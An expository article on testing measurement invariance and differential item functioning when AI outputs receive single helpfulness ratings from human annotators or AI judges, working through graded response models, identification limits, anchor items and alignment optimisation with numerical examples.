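# Testing measurement invariance with a single rating of AI outputs

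## Ratings, thresholds and the comparison they are used for

Evaluations of AI systems often reduce the quality of a response to one number. A human or machine evaluator reads the response and answers a question such as "How helpful is this response?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers and researchers then average the ratings and compare the averages between the companies whose systems wrote the responses, or between the groups that rated them. The comparison assumes that responses of equal quality are equally likely to get a 4, whoever wrote them and whoever rates them. Psychometricians, who study measurement in education and psychology, call this assumption measurement invariance. They have tested it on exams and questionnaires for decades, often with item response theory, which uses statistical models to link answers to an unobserved trait. Their usual tests need several questions about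 the same trait, but a helpfulness rating comes from only one.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each contribute a large batch of outputs (an output is one AI response). Two evaluator populations rate them for helpfulness from 1 to 5: contract annotators, and a set of AI judges, which are language models acting as graders. Each output gets one rating from one evaluator. The mean ratings, invented for the purpose, are these:

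| | Contract annotators | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3.95 | 4.36 |
| Developer B | 3.48 | 3.95 |

Annotators and judges both rate developer A above developer B, but the judges give both developers higher ratings than the annotators do. Someone who saw only the annotators' mean for A and the judges' mean for B would conclude that the two developers were level.

A gap in this table could have several causes. A's outputs may really be more helpful. One population may be more lenient and rate all outputs higher. The populations may use the ends of the scale differently, since some people almost never give a 1 or a 5. Or they may disagree about what helpfulness is, with one group rewarding thoroughness and the other brevity.

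Leniency is easiest to see when two populations rate the same material, because the quality of the material then cannot explain the gap. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), four AI evaluators and a panel of experts scored the same simulated counselling transcripts. On one measure, the AI evaluators averaged between 1.17 and 1.93 points above the panel. On another, one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was within a tenth of a point of the panel, so leniency can depend on the question as well as the evaluator. *StereoTales* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of how harmful various stereotyped associations are, and found large differences in harshness between model families. Most of that variation was a shift in overall level, since it shrank a good deal once the researchers subtracted each evaluator's mean.

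*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes "centrality", a preference for the middle categories over the ends of the scale, which brings the ratings of good and bad outputs closer together. The meaning of helpfulness also depends on guidelines that differ from study to study. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) asked annotators how helpful a response was "in addressing the user's request" and reserved the top category for responses that, among other things, include useful examples or reasoning when needed and avoid irrelevant content. An annotator without those instructions might well give a 5 to a longer or shorter response.

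*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) contains a close real counterpart of the table. An AI judge and three human raters used the same rubrics to score a sample of submissions that participants had produced with GPT-family or Claude-family models. The judge scored the GPT submissions 0.33 points higher than the humans did, and the Claude submissions 0.15 points higher. Only the difference between those gaps, 0.18 points (p = 0.07), would distort a ranking of the two families. This result neither establishes nor rules out that the judge favours GPT. An uneven gap also need not mean favouritism. In the invented table, the judges are equally lenient towards both developers, yet they exceed the annotators by 0.41 for A and 0.47 for B, because A's outputs sit nearer the top of the scale, where scores have less room to rise.

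### From quality to rating

Writing down how a rating comes about helps show how that can happen. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, describe the process for AI judges in a few steps, which also make sense for people.

Latent quality, q, is the output's unobserved level of helpfulness, a position on a line with no natural units. The evaluator reads the output and forms an impression, which equals q plus noise. The noise covers everything that might make the same output look better or worse on another occasion. The rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5, so the evaluator divides the line into five bands and reports the one in which the impression falls. The four cut points between bands are called thresholds, and they run from b_2, where a 1 turns into a 2, to b_5, where a 4 turns into a 5.

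A rating of at least k means that the impression cleared b_k. Its probability is therefore the probability that the noise exceeds the distance from q up to b_k. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is hard to tell from the familiar bell curve but has a simpler formula, the answer is

P(rating at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b_k)))

This is the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply ratings respond to differences in latent quality. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8/a, so a large a means little noise. Factor analysts, who use closely related models, call this parameter a loading.

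Suppose a = 2 and the annotators' thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 1. For an output with q = 0.5, the chance of getting at least a 4 is 1/(1 + exp(−2 × (0.5 − 0))) = 0.73. The chance of a 5 is 1/(1 + exp(−2 × (0.5 − 1))) = 0.27. The chance of exactly a 4 is the difference, 0.46. The same method gives 0.22 for a 3, 0.04 for a 2 and under 0.01 for a 1. The mean rating is 3.95, which is the annotators' figure for developer A.

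The rest of the table follows if all of A's outputs have quality 0.5, all of B's have quality 0, and each of the judges' thresholds lies half a unit below the annotators'. (Real outputs vary, of course. One quality per developer keeps the arithmetic short.)

Discrimination, a, determines how strongly ratings respond to a change in quality. With a = 2, moving an output from q = −0.5 to q = 0.5 raises its chance of being rated at least 4 from 0.27 to 0.73. With a = 1, the same improvement raises that chance only from 0.38 to 0.62.

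Each rival explanation for a gap now corresponds to a different change in the model. Better outputs have higher q. Leniency lowers all of a population's thresholds by the same amount, and severity raises them all by the same amount. Avoiding the end categories lowers b_2 and raises b_5 but leaves the middle thresholds unchanged. Suppose the annotators' outer thresholds were −3 and 2 instead of −2 and 1. An output with q = 0.5 would then average 3.73 instead of 3.95, but a poor one with q = −1.5 would average 2.27 instead of 2.05. A population that avoids the end categories can therefore look severe on one developer's outputs and lenient on another's.

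A different idea of helpfulness is harder to assign to either a or the thresholds, because it changes what the judges are responding to. Suppose they partly reward length, so that their impression is q plus a length effect plus noise. If length is unrelated to helpfulness and varies to the same degree in both developers' outputs, the length effect behaves much like extra noise and lowers a. If B's outputs are systematically shorter, the judges penalise B, and the ratings look as if higher thresholds applied only to B.

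### Invariance, DIF and impact

Measurement invariance is a statement about what happens at a fixed latent quality. Writing g for the group, it requires

P(rating = k | q, g) = P(rating = k | q)

for every category k, every quality q and every group g. Once q is known, in other words, the group adds nothing to a prediction of the rating. In the graded response model this comes down to equal discrimination and equal thresholds in all groups. Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, traces the general definition to a 1993 article by William Meredith, who credited it to Gideon Mellenbergh's work of 1989 on biased test questions.

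The group g can be either the developer or the evaluator population. If g is the developer, invariance means that a given population has the same probability of giving each rating to equally good outputs, whether A or B produced them. If g is the evaluator population, invariance means that an output of given quality has the same probability of receiving each rating, whichever population rates it. In the invented table, with the parameters above, invariance holds between developers but not between populations.

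Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, illustrates measurement invariance with an instrument that estimates perimeters. If it reads too high on rectangles but not on circles with the same perimeter, it lacks invariance, because shape should not affect the estimate. Judges who favor long answers also lack invariance, because they rate a longer answer higher than an equally good shorter one.

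An item is one question that evaluators answer about an output, and a failure of invariance in a particular item is called differential item functioning, or DIF. Wells calls DIF uniform when the curve linking quality to ratings shifts sideways for one group but keeps its slope, as with severity, and nonuniform when the discrimination differs. Impact is a real difference between the groups in the latent trait itself. If A's outputs are better than B's, an invariant item should give A higher ratings, and that difference needs no correction. A gap in mean ratings can therefore come from impact, DIF or both, and the difficulty is telling which.

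Wells points out that a physical measurement can be checked against a gold standard, which is how one would find two shapes with equal perimeters. Latent traits such as helpfulness have no gold standard, so nobody can take an output from A and an output from B that are known to be equally helpful and compare their ratings.

### Identification

A model's parameters are identified when only one set of values could have produced the distribution of the data. If they are not identified, a larger sample will not determine their values. Suppose two parcels weigh 10 kilograms together. They might weigh 4 and 6, or 1 and 9. Weighing the pair repeatedly on better scales would give a more precise total but not the individual weights, so the individual weights are not identified.

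Ratings have a similar problem, but with a difference instead of a sum. In the graded response model, the probabilities depend on q and b_k only through q − b_k. In the example, B's outputs have quality 0 and the annotators' thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Suppose instead that B's outputs are as good as A's, at 0.5, but the annotators' thresholds for B are half a unit higher, perhaps because they dislike B's house style. Every q − b_k is the same as before, so each category has the same probability and the mean is still 3.48. The difference between A's and B's ratings is pure impact in the first case and pure DIF in the second, and no number of ratings of this sort could distinguish the two.

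More generally, as Choi and colleagues note, one can shift q and all the thresholds together, or stretch them together and shrink a to match, without changing any probability. They fix the scale by setting the mean of latent quality to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. For one group, this is just a choice of units, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. With two groups, it can become a substantive claim. Setting both developers' mean quality to 0 assumes no impact, while giving both the same thresholds assumes no DIF. In *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, Wu and Estabrook (2016) similarly warn that, in multi-item tests, conditions that only fix the scale in a baseline model may become real restrictions once a researcher adds an invariance constraint. Different choices of these conditions can then lead to different conclusions.

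Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to 19 sources of news summaries, most of them language models, on four questions with seven-point scales. On raw means, T5 ranked highest among the models. After a correction for rater severity and centrality, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the human-written summaries. They take this as evidence that raw scores misrepresent how the models rank, and it may be. But they fitted the correction to each source separately, because identification problems prevented them from estimating a version that included source as a term. The new ranking therefore depends on the separate fits having comparable scales, and that comparability is close to what is in question.

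### Two meanings of "across developers"

An outside evaluator can have every developer's outputs rated using the same question, guidelines and pool of evaluators, with A's and B's outputs mixed together. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* makes this kind of comparison. DIF is still possible, since evaluators may respond to length, tone or formatting that is more common in one developer's outputs. But the overall severity of a population of evaluators applies to both developers alike, so it cannot by itself cause the worse one to be rated higher.

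Or each developer can score its own outputs in its own way. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 and reported that the model handled harmful requests sent in a single message badly a little more often than the company's other recent models did. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from its production traffic and from human testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Both companies compare a new model with their own earlier ones, which is reasonable. Comparing Anthropic's figures with OpenAI's is a problem because the requests come from different sources and each company applies its own criteria. The developer and the instrument change together, so a reader can't separate their effects. In the invented table, this corresponds to comparing A's mean from the annotators with B's mean from the judges.

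A shared scale from 1 to 5 would not solve this, because an instrument also includes its annotators, guidelines and rules for discarding samples. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset that Nvidia built for training reward models (models that score other models' responses), about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness on five points. The team clarified its guidelines during the project, including how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions were unclear, and discarded about 10% of the samples because the annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Another developer could copy the question exactly and still end up with different thresholds.

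### One item, several indicators

In an exam, a single question yields more or less a single measurement per candidate, since each candidate answers it once. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies Meredith's definition to AI in that setting: the language model takes a personality test, and its answers are the data. With helpfulness ratings, the output takes the candidate's place and the evaluator is part of the measuring apparatus, so a single question can yield more than one measurement.

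*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) separates the effects of items, raters and thresholds. Its model is related to the graded response model but compares neighbouring categories. The log-odds of the higher rating equal the object's position on the latent scale minus the item's difficulty, the rater's severity and a threshold. With only one item, the difficulty term is constant and merges into the thresholds. The rater term remains, because different raters can answer the same question about the same object.

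An indicator is one observed variable that depends on latent quality. If three annotators answer "How helpful is this response?" about the same output, there is one item but three indicators. Choi and colleagues get four indicators from a single AI judge by giving it four versions of the same request: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. These indicators are easy to produce, but they all share the judge's biases. If the judge favors long answers, it will probably rate them higher in every version, and the latent variable model will count that bias as quality. In the running example, each output has one rating from one evaluator, so there is one item and one indicator.

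## How the tests work when there are several items

Suppose one pool of evaluators rates outputs from two developers, group 1 and group 2. They rate each output from 1 to 5 on three items: how helpful it is, how fully it answers the request, and how easy it would be to act on. If the three ratings depend on a single latent quality, an item that works differently in group 2 will have ratings there that are inconsistent with those on the other two items. Invariance tests are used to find such items, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which items to compare them against.

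### A separate scale for each item

With several items, factor analysts give each item its own version of the impression that an output makes on an evaluator:

impression = ν + λq + noise

Here ν is the item's intercept, λ is its loading, and the noise has variance θ. The evaluator gives at least a k if the impression exceeds a cut point, τ_k. Factor analysts call the τ's thresholds too, but they lie on the item's own impression scale, whereas the thresholds b_k of the graded response model lie on the scale of latent quality. Muthén and Asparouhov (2002), in *Latent Variable Analysis With Categorical Outcomes*, give formulas for moving between the two versions. With an intercept included and normally distributed noise, they come to

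a = λ/√θ and b_k = (τ_k − ν)/λ

The extra parameters separate leniency on an item, which raises ν, from reluctance to give a 1 or a 5, which changes the spacing of the cut points.

The disadvantage is that many more sets of values now fit the same data. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (2025) sets out the equations with which Wu and Estabrook convert one such set into another. For a single item they reduce to

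new τ_k = τ_k/δ + γ

new ν = (ν + λβ)/δ + γ

new λ = λd/δ

new θ = θ/δ²

while latent quality becomes (q − β)/d. The shift β and stretch d of the quality scale are the same freedom that a single item leaves. The shift γ and stretch δ of each item's impression scale are new. With three items, that leaves eight arbitrary choices in each group: two for each item and two for latent quality.

Counting the parameters confirms this. By Muthén and Asparouhov's formula, p items with r cut points in total can support at most p(p − 1)/2 + r parameters per group, because the only usable information is the correlations between pairs of items and the proportions in each category. Three items with four cut points each can therefore support at most 3 + 12 = 15 parameters. The model has 23: 12 cut points, three intercepts, three loadings, three noise variances, and the mean and variance of latent quality.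 The eight arbitrary choices reduce that number to 15.

### The sequence of models

The analyst starts with a baseline, or configural, model that has the same structure in both groups, with three items reflecting one quality, but lets the parameters differ. To settle the eight choices, the analyst can set every intercept to 0, every noise variance to 1, and the mean and variance of latent quality to 0 and 1 in each group. Each later model makes one more type of parameter equal across groups and drops any of these settings that are no longer necessary.

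| Model | Made equal across groups | Now free in group 2 | Net restrictions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cut points | 12 cut points | 3 intercepts, 3 noise variances | 6 |
| Equal loadings (metric) | 3 loadings | variance of quality | 2 |
| Equal intercepts (scalar) | 3 intercepts | mean of quality | 2 |
| Equal noise (strict) | 3 noise variances | nothing | 3 |

Invariance defined in terms of rating probabilities requires all four steps. Scalar invariance makes the thresholds b_k equal, but the discrimination a can still differ because it depends on the noise as well as the loading. Many analysts stop at scalar invariance because they want to compare latent means and don't think that requires equal noise.

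Each model is nested in the one before it: it is the same model with some parameters set equal. It can never fit better, so the test is whether it fits worse by more than chance would explain. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods. If the added restrictions are true and the sample is large, it follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are net restrictions. Suppose the log-likelihood is −5,210.3 for the baseline and −5,216.9 with equal cut points. The statistic is then 13.2 on 6 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.04, some evidence that the cut points differ. Software for ordered items often uses a form of least squares instead of maximum likelihood, and the simple difference between two fit statistics then needs a correction.

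semTests' *Measurement invariance with ordinal indicators*, a worked example for a statistics package, applies the first two comparisons to nine test scores from pupils at two schools, each cut into four categories. Equal cut points gave p-values of about 0.71 and equal loadings gave p-values of about 0.99. As the example warns, a large p-value does not prove equality. The baseline itself fitted badly, with p-values below 0.001, so the later steps show only that the added restrictions did not make a poor model noticeably worse.

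### Why the cut points come first

An item in the baseline model might have estimated cut points of −2, −1, 0 and 1 in group 1, and −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7 in group 2. Halving group 1's values and adding 0.2 gives group 2's exactly. The groups may therefore have identical cut points, with the difference in the estimates due entirely to the zero and unit that the analyst chose for each group's impression scale.

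Two cut points determine the shift and the stretch, and the other two test whether the same shift and stretch fit them as well. If group 2's last cut point were 1.2 instead of 0.7, no shift and stretch would align all four, and the evaluators would seem unusually reluctant to give that group a 5. semTools' *Syntax for measurement equivalence*, the manual page for a function that writes these models, gives the same rule. For each item, holding one cut point equal across the groups allows the intercept to be estimated in group 2, and holding a second one equal allows the noise variance to be estimated too. The two groups' impression scales then have the same zero and unit.

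An analyst who tests the loadings before doing this can get an answer that depends on the units. Suppose the baseline, with all noise variances set to 1, gives two items loadings of 1 and 2 in group 1, and 0.5 and 1 in group 2. Both loadings have halved, so they could be equal if quality varies half as much in group 2. A baseline that instead sets the total variance of each impression to 1, another common convention, fits the data equally well but gives loadings of 0.71 and 0.89 in group 1, and 0.45 and 0.71 in group 2. The first loading is now 37% lower in group 2 and the second is 21% lower. A change in the spread of quality cannot account for both, so the analyst rejects equal loadings.

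Wu and Estabrook set out to remove this problem. They worked out which transformations leave the probabilities of all response patterns unchanged, and used them to derive the conditions for each level of invariance without relying on any particular baseline. Practice still varies. *Scale length does matter* describes the older order, in which analysts equate loadings first and cut points second, with the intercepts fixed at 0. *AI literacy for self-regulated learning among pre-service teachers* used that order to compare men and women on 30 items, but cautioned that it is not universal. *Implications of alternative parameterizations in structural equation models for longitudinal categorical variables* found conflicting advice about which constraints to impose, and incompatible claims about which of them are equivalent.

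Much of the older practice follows the identification conditions that Roger Millsap and Jenn Yun-Tein published in 2004. They set every intercept to 0 in all groups. In the reference group, they set the mean of latent quality to 0 and the noise variances to 1. One item, the marker, has a loading of 1 in every group. Two of the marker's cut points are held equal across groups, as is one cut point for each of the other items.

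For the three questions about outputs, these conditions leave 15 free parameters per group, the maximum, so this baseline fits exactly as well as the one described above. The later tests differ, however. Because the intercepts stay at 0, leniency on one item can only appear as a shift in its cut points, and the item can fail a test of equal cut points even if their spacing is ordinary. In Wu and Estabrook's sequence, the item would pass that test and fail the one for intercepts, which is more informative about what went wrong.

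### Items with two or three categories

An item with three categories has only two cut points, and both are used to fix the shift and the stretch, so equal cut points have to be assumed and cannot be tested. *Social environment and brain structure in adolescent mental health* compared boys and girls and could test equal cut points only for its family support items, which had four categories. The items in its other three scales had three categories.

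A binary item, such as a judgment that a response is harmful or harmless, has a single cut point. The probability of a "yes" depends on q only through (ν − τ + λq)/√θ, which is a straight line in q. Each group therefore provides only two numbers per item, the line's height and slope, to determine four parameters. Suppose the line is −0.5 + q in group 1 and 2q in group 2. If we set τ = 0 and λ = 1 in both groups, then ν = −0.5 and θ = 1 give group 1's line, and ν = 0 and θ = 0.25 give group 2's. The cut points and loadings are now equal even though the lines differ, because the intercept and the noise account for the difference. The same can be done for any pair of upward-sloping lines.

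Software can hide the fact that a hypothesis is untestable without extra restrictions. Perez (2025), in *measEq.syntax (Wu&Estabrook) for binary items*, simulated binary data and found that the fit statistic rose from 219 to 255 when he made cut points and loadings equal, though in theory it should not have changed. Victoria Savalei replied that the program had restricted the intercepts and noise variances by default, which made the hypothesis testable.

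A joint test is still possible. Starlinger (2026), in *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance with Binary Data*, asked how to compare five yes-or-no items about ADHD symptoms over four occasions. Terrence Jorgensen, who wrote the semTools function, advised comparing the baseline directly with a model that equates cut points, loadings and intercepts together. If that model fits worse, at least one of the three differs, but the test cannot show which. Starlinger's team had merged the original categories because some answers were rare, which removed the cut points needed for separate tests.

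### Only relative DIF is identified

Return to the three questions with five categories, and suppose that the cut points and loadings have passed their tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every loading be 1 and let quality vary equally in both groups. Each item then has a location, which is the average of its thresholds on the quality scale. A lower location means that high ratings are easier to get. With the mean quality of both groups set to 0, the locations are these:

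| Item | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Answers the request | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Easy to act on | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Two readings predict exactly the same ratings. In the first reading, group 2's outputs are better by 0.4. Raising that group's mean to 0.4 raises its item locations by the same amount, to 0, 0.5 and 1.4. The first two items then match group 1 exactly, and the third is harsher on group 2, perhaps because evaluators dislike the formatting of group 2's outputs. In the second reading, the groups are equally good, as the table assumes, and the first two items are too easy on group 2.

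Intermediate readings are also possible. If group 2's mean is m, its DIF is m − 0.4 on each of the first two items and m on the third. Rating more outputs would not narrow the possible values of m.

The data do fix the distances between items. The first two are 0.5 apart in both groups, whatever m is. The third lies 1.0 above the first in group 1 and 1.4 above it in group 2. In *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, Bechger and Maris (2014) argue that the observations identify the relative difficulties of items but not the difficulty of any one item, so they define DIF for pairs of items. In the example, their approach would show that the third item has moved relative to the other two, but not which of the three changed in difficulty between the groups.

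To go further, an analyst needs an anchor, an item assumed to work identically in both groups. Anchoring on the first two items gives m = 0.4 and puts all the DIF on the third. Anchoring on the third gives m = 0 and puts the DIF on the first two. In item response theory, the usual likelihood-ratio test for one item takes this form: the anchors have equal parameters throughout, and the analyst compares a model in which the studied item's discrimination and thresholds are equal with one in which they are free. Its p-value takes the anchors for granted. (An output can also serve as an anchor, if there is reason to think that both groups treat it alike.)

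The assumption is easy to miss in Muthén and Asparouhov's analysis of eight questions about property offences. In a sample of 7,326 young Americans, women scored lower than men on the underlying trait, but were more likely to admit to shoplifting than men at the same level of the trait. That conclusion assumes the other seven questions are fair on the whole. The same answers would also fit if the shoplifting question were fair and women under-reported the other seven offences. This is less plausible because seven questions would have to be biased instead of one, but that is a judgment about offences and questionnaires, not a statistical result.

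With only three items, a majority can be just two, which is weak evidence that the third is the biased one. The evidence is weaker still if "helpful" and "answers the request" are nearly the same question, since a bias towards long responses would probably raise both. The tests also can't detect a bias that affects all the items equally. If the third item's location in group 2 had been 0.6, all three differences would have been −0.4, every test in the sequence would have passed, and the whole gap would have counted as better quality, even if the evaluators were just being generous to that developer.

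In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) propose a way to choose the shift between groups without naming anchor items in advance. They use the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, to find the shift that concentrates the differences in as few items as possible. In the example, m = 0.4 gives absolute differences of 0, 0 and 0.4, which is as unequal as three such numbers can be. The method automates the preference for attributing the differences to one item rather than two, but it does not test whether that preference is right.

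### Alignment optimisation

With many groups, at least one test in the sequence tends to fail, and analysts often respond by freeing the worst-fitting parameters one at a time. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) warns that a long series of such changes can easily end in the wrong model. In 2014, Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed an alternative called alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment. According to *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (Marsh, 2016), the method is attractive because it estimates each group's mean and variance without requiring exact invariance.

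It starts from the baseline, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group. If group g really has mean α_g and variance ψ_g, the baseline parameters of its items have to change to compensate. For continuous ratings, where intercepts do the work of thresholds, the new values are

λ_g = λ_g0 / √ψ_g

ν_g = ν_g0 − α_g λ_g0 / √ψ_g

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline estimate. One group keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1 as a reference, and the other means and variances are free. Alignment chooses them to minimise the total loss

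F = Σ w_gh [f(λ_g − λ_h) + f(ν_g − ν_h)]

summed over all items and all pairs of groups g and h. The weight w_gh is the square root of the product of the two sample sizes, so large groups count for more. The function f is

f(x) = (x² + ε)^(1/4)

with ε a small number such as 0.01 that keeps the curve smooth at zero. For ordered ratings, thresholds take the place of intercepts.

Apart from ε, f is the square root of the size of the difference. A difference four times as large adds only twice as much to the loss, so one large difference adds less than several medium ones. In the example, only the mean of group 2, m, is free to vary, and without ε the loss is 2√|m − 0.4| + √|m|. The loss is 1.26 at m = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.63 at m = 0.4. With ε = 0.01, the minimum moves slightly, to about m = 0.37.

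The answer depends on the loss function. If f squared the differences instead, it would penalize large ones more heavily, and the total loss would be smallest at m = 0.27, with DIF of −0.13 on each of the first two items and 0.27 on the third.

Cheung compares alignment to rotation in exploratory factor analysis because alignment re-expresses the baseline without changing its fit. The fit therefore cannot show whether the chosen means are right. They are right if most parameters are nearly invariant and a few differ a lot, which is the pattern that f favours. A single item would not provide a majority of nearly invariant parameters for f to favour.

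### Whether valid comparison requires invariance

Sočan (2026) reports that researchers widely regard scalar invariance as essential for comparing the mean scores of groups, and argues that comparing individuals requires even more, because two people from different groups with the same total score may still differ in their expected level of the trait. The same would apply to two outputs from different developers with the same total score. Muthén and Asparouhov ask that most items, rather than all, have equal thresholds and loadings across groups. They ask for this because the groups need more than a common scale. It should also be plausible that the items measure something with the same meaning in each group.

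Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke rejected the requirement in 2023. They treat DIF as an ordinary interaction between items and groups. A drug can have an average effect even if it works better for some patients than for others. Similarly, group 2 can be 0.27 ahead on average when it is 0.4 ahead on two questions and level on the third. They also object to the idea that a comparison should reflect "true" differences instead of measurement differences, because researchers have to infer the true differences from the same answers.

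Robitzsch and Lüdtke also worry about what happens to the items that fail. If ease of use is part of helpfulness, dropping the question about it because group 2 does badly removes a real weakness from the comparison. With more than two groups, freeing different items in different groups means that Poland and Germany may be compared on one set of questions and Poland and Austria on another. They would rather remove an item for a substantive reason than a statistical one. They consider it defensible to fit a model with equal parameters even when it is known to be wrong, and to weight every item's misfit equally, which gives 0.27 in the example. They add that with fewer than about 20 items, the data are unlikely to show whether DIF consists of a few large differences or many small ones.

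*Does strict invariance matter?* supports the requirement with simulations of ordered items. For items with three or more categories, comparisons of latent means were similar whether or not the model held the noise equal. Comparisons of observed means were valid only under full strict invariance, and unequal noise biased them. With noisier ratings (a = 1 instead of 2), the annotators' mean for developer A would have been 3.74 instead of 3.95, because ratings of a good output have more room to fall than to rise. This bias matters for AI evaluations because they usually report observed means.

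Robitzsch and Lüdtke's general objection to simulations is that whoever runs one decides in advance what the true difference is and what form DIF takes, whereas a researcher with real data knows neither. This is a good objection to simulations that generate a few faulty items and then find that alignment or partial invariance works best. It has less force against the result about noise, because a gap of 0.21 between two equally good outputs should trouble anyone who accepts that outputs have a latent quality.

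The two sides disagree about the average over items partly because they have different quantities in mind. If the three questions together define helpfulness, 0.27 is a reasonable estimate of group 2's lead. If the questions are imperfect measures of something else, and the claim is that group 2's outputs are better whichever question is used, the third question contradicts that claim even though the average favors group 2.

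## What one rating per output cannot identify

Invariance tests that use several items check whether any item's ratings are out of line with the rest. If evaluators answer only "How helpful is this response?" and each output gets a single rating, there is no other item to compare with and no second rating of the same output. The data for each group are then just the percentages of outputs rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

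### A formula for the percentages

As before, an evaluator's impression of an output is its latent quality plus noise, and the thresholds determine which rating follows. Suppose that quality in group g follows a bell curve with mean m_g and variance v_g. The noise also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1/a_g, where a_g is the discrimination. (Normal noise replaces the logistic noise used earlier because the sum of two independent normal quantities is normal, which simplifies the algebra.) Impressions in the group then have mean m_g and standard deviation

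s_g = √(v_g + 1/a_g²)

Let t_gk be the group's threshold between a rating of k and one of k + 1. An output gets at most a k if the impression is no higher than t_gk, so

P(rating at most k in group g) = Φ((t_gk − m_g)/s_g)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The group can be a developer or an evaluator population.

Mean quality enters this formula only through the differences t_gk − m_g, so raising m_g and all four thresholds by the same amount leaves every percentage unchanged. Discrimination, the variance of quality and the variance of the noise enter only through s_g, so any combination of them that gives the same s_g gives the same percentages.

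*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from factor analysis, where the impression is the loading λ times q, plus noise. A single observed variable has only a location and a scale. The location combines the loading with the latent mean, and the scale combines the loading, the latent variance and the error variance. Dividing the impression and its thresholds by λ gives the formula above, in which the loading affects only the scale.

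A count of parameters gives the same result. Muthén and Asparouhov's 2002 formula allows one item with four cut points only four parameters per group, since there are no correlations between items. The factor model has nine: four cut points, an intercept, a loading, a noise variance, and the mean and variance of quality. Choosing a zero and a unit for the impression scale and for the quality scale removes four. That leaves five, one too many, because the data do not determine how s_g divides between noise and real differences in quality.

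### Better outputs or lower thresholds

Put the thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and let m = 0 and s = 1. An impression must then be 1.5 standard deviations above average to earn a 5, and 6.7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. If quality rises by 0.5, the average impression rises to 0.5 and the threshold for a 5 is only one standard deviation above it, so 15.9% of outputs get a 5. If quality stays at 0 but the evaluators lower every threshold by 0.5, the threshold for a 5 moves to 1.0, which is again one standard deviation above average. The other categories work the same way:

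| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.00 |
| Quality higher by 0.5 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 3.48 |
| Every threshold lower by 0.5 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 3.48 |

A rise from 3.00 to 3.48 is therefore equally consistent with better outputs and with less severe evaluators. It is also consistent with worse outputs, because the percentages would again be those in the last two rows if quality fell by 0.5 and every threshold fell by 1. Without a limit on how far the thresholds can move, the ratings cannot be used to tell whether quality rose or fell. Knowing that two evaluator populations had rated the same material would help, but that knowledge comes from the study's design, not from the ratings.

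Analysts often follow their software's conventions without noticing that these determine whether a difference between groups appears in the means and standard deviations or in the thresholds. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) gives an example in which survey respondents describe themselves as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". The percentages are 55, 25 and 20 in group A, and 55, 30 and 15 in group B. A program that fits each group separately usually sets both means to 0 and both standard deviations to 1. The whole difference then appears in the thresholds, so that members of A call themselves very happy from 0.84 standard deviations above their group's mean, and members of B only from 1.04.

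Bond and Lang find this convention unsatisfactory because it rules out the difference in happiness that the researcher wanted to study. They prefer to give both groups the same thresholds and let the means and standard deviations differ. This assumption is usually more useful, but it rules out any difference in how the groups report their happiness.

With common thresholds at 0 and 1, the estimated mean is −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B, even though A has more people in the top category and no more in the bottom one. A has so few people in the middle category that its bell curve has to be wide. More than half of each group is below 0, so the wider curve also has a lower mean.

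Padgett finds this ambiguity in real data from a single question about happiness, asked in many countries. Respondents in Indonesia gave higher answers than the model predicted for people at the same latent level. Indonesians may be happier, or they may tend to give higher answers, and Padgett accepts that a single item cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why equal discrimination is untestable

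Suppose one group has s = 1 and another has s = 1.3, with the same thresholds. The second group's ratings are more spread out. If the first group has discrimination a = 2, its noise variance is 0.25 and its quality variance is 0.75. The second group's total variance is 1.3², or 1.69. Its discrimination could still be 2, with a quality variance of 1.44, which would mean its outputs differ more in quality. Or its quality variance could still be 0.75, with a noise variance of 0.94, which would put discrimination at about 1.03, roughly half the first group's. Both explanations give the same rating percentages.

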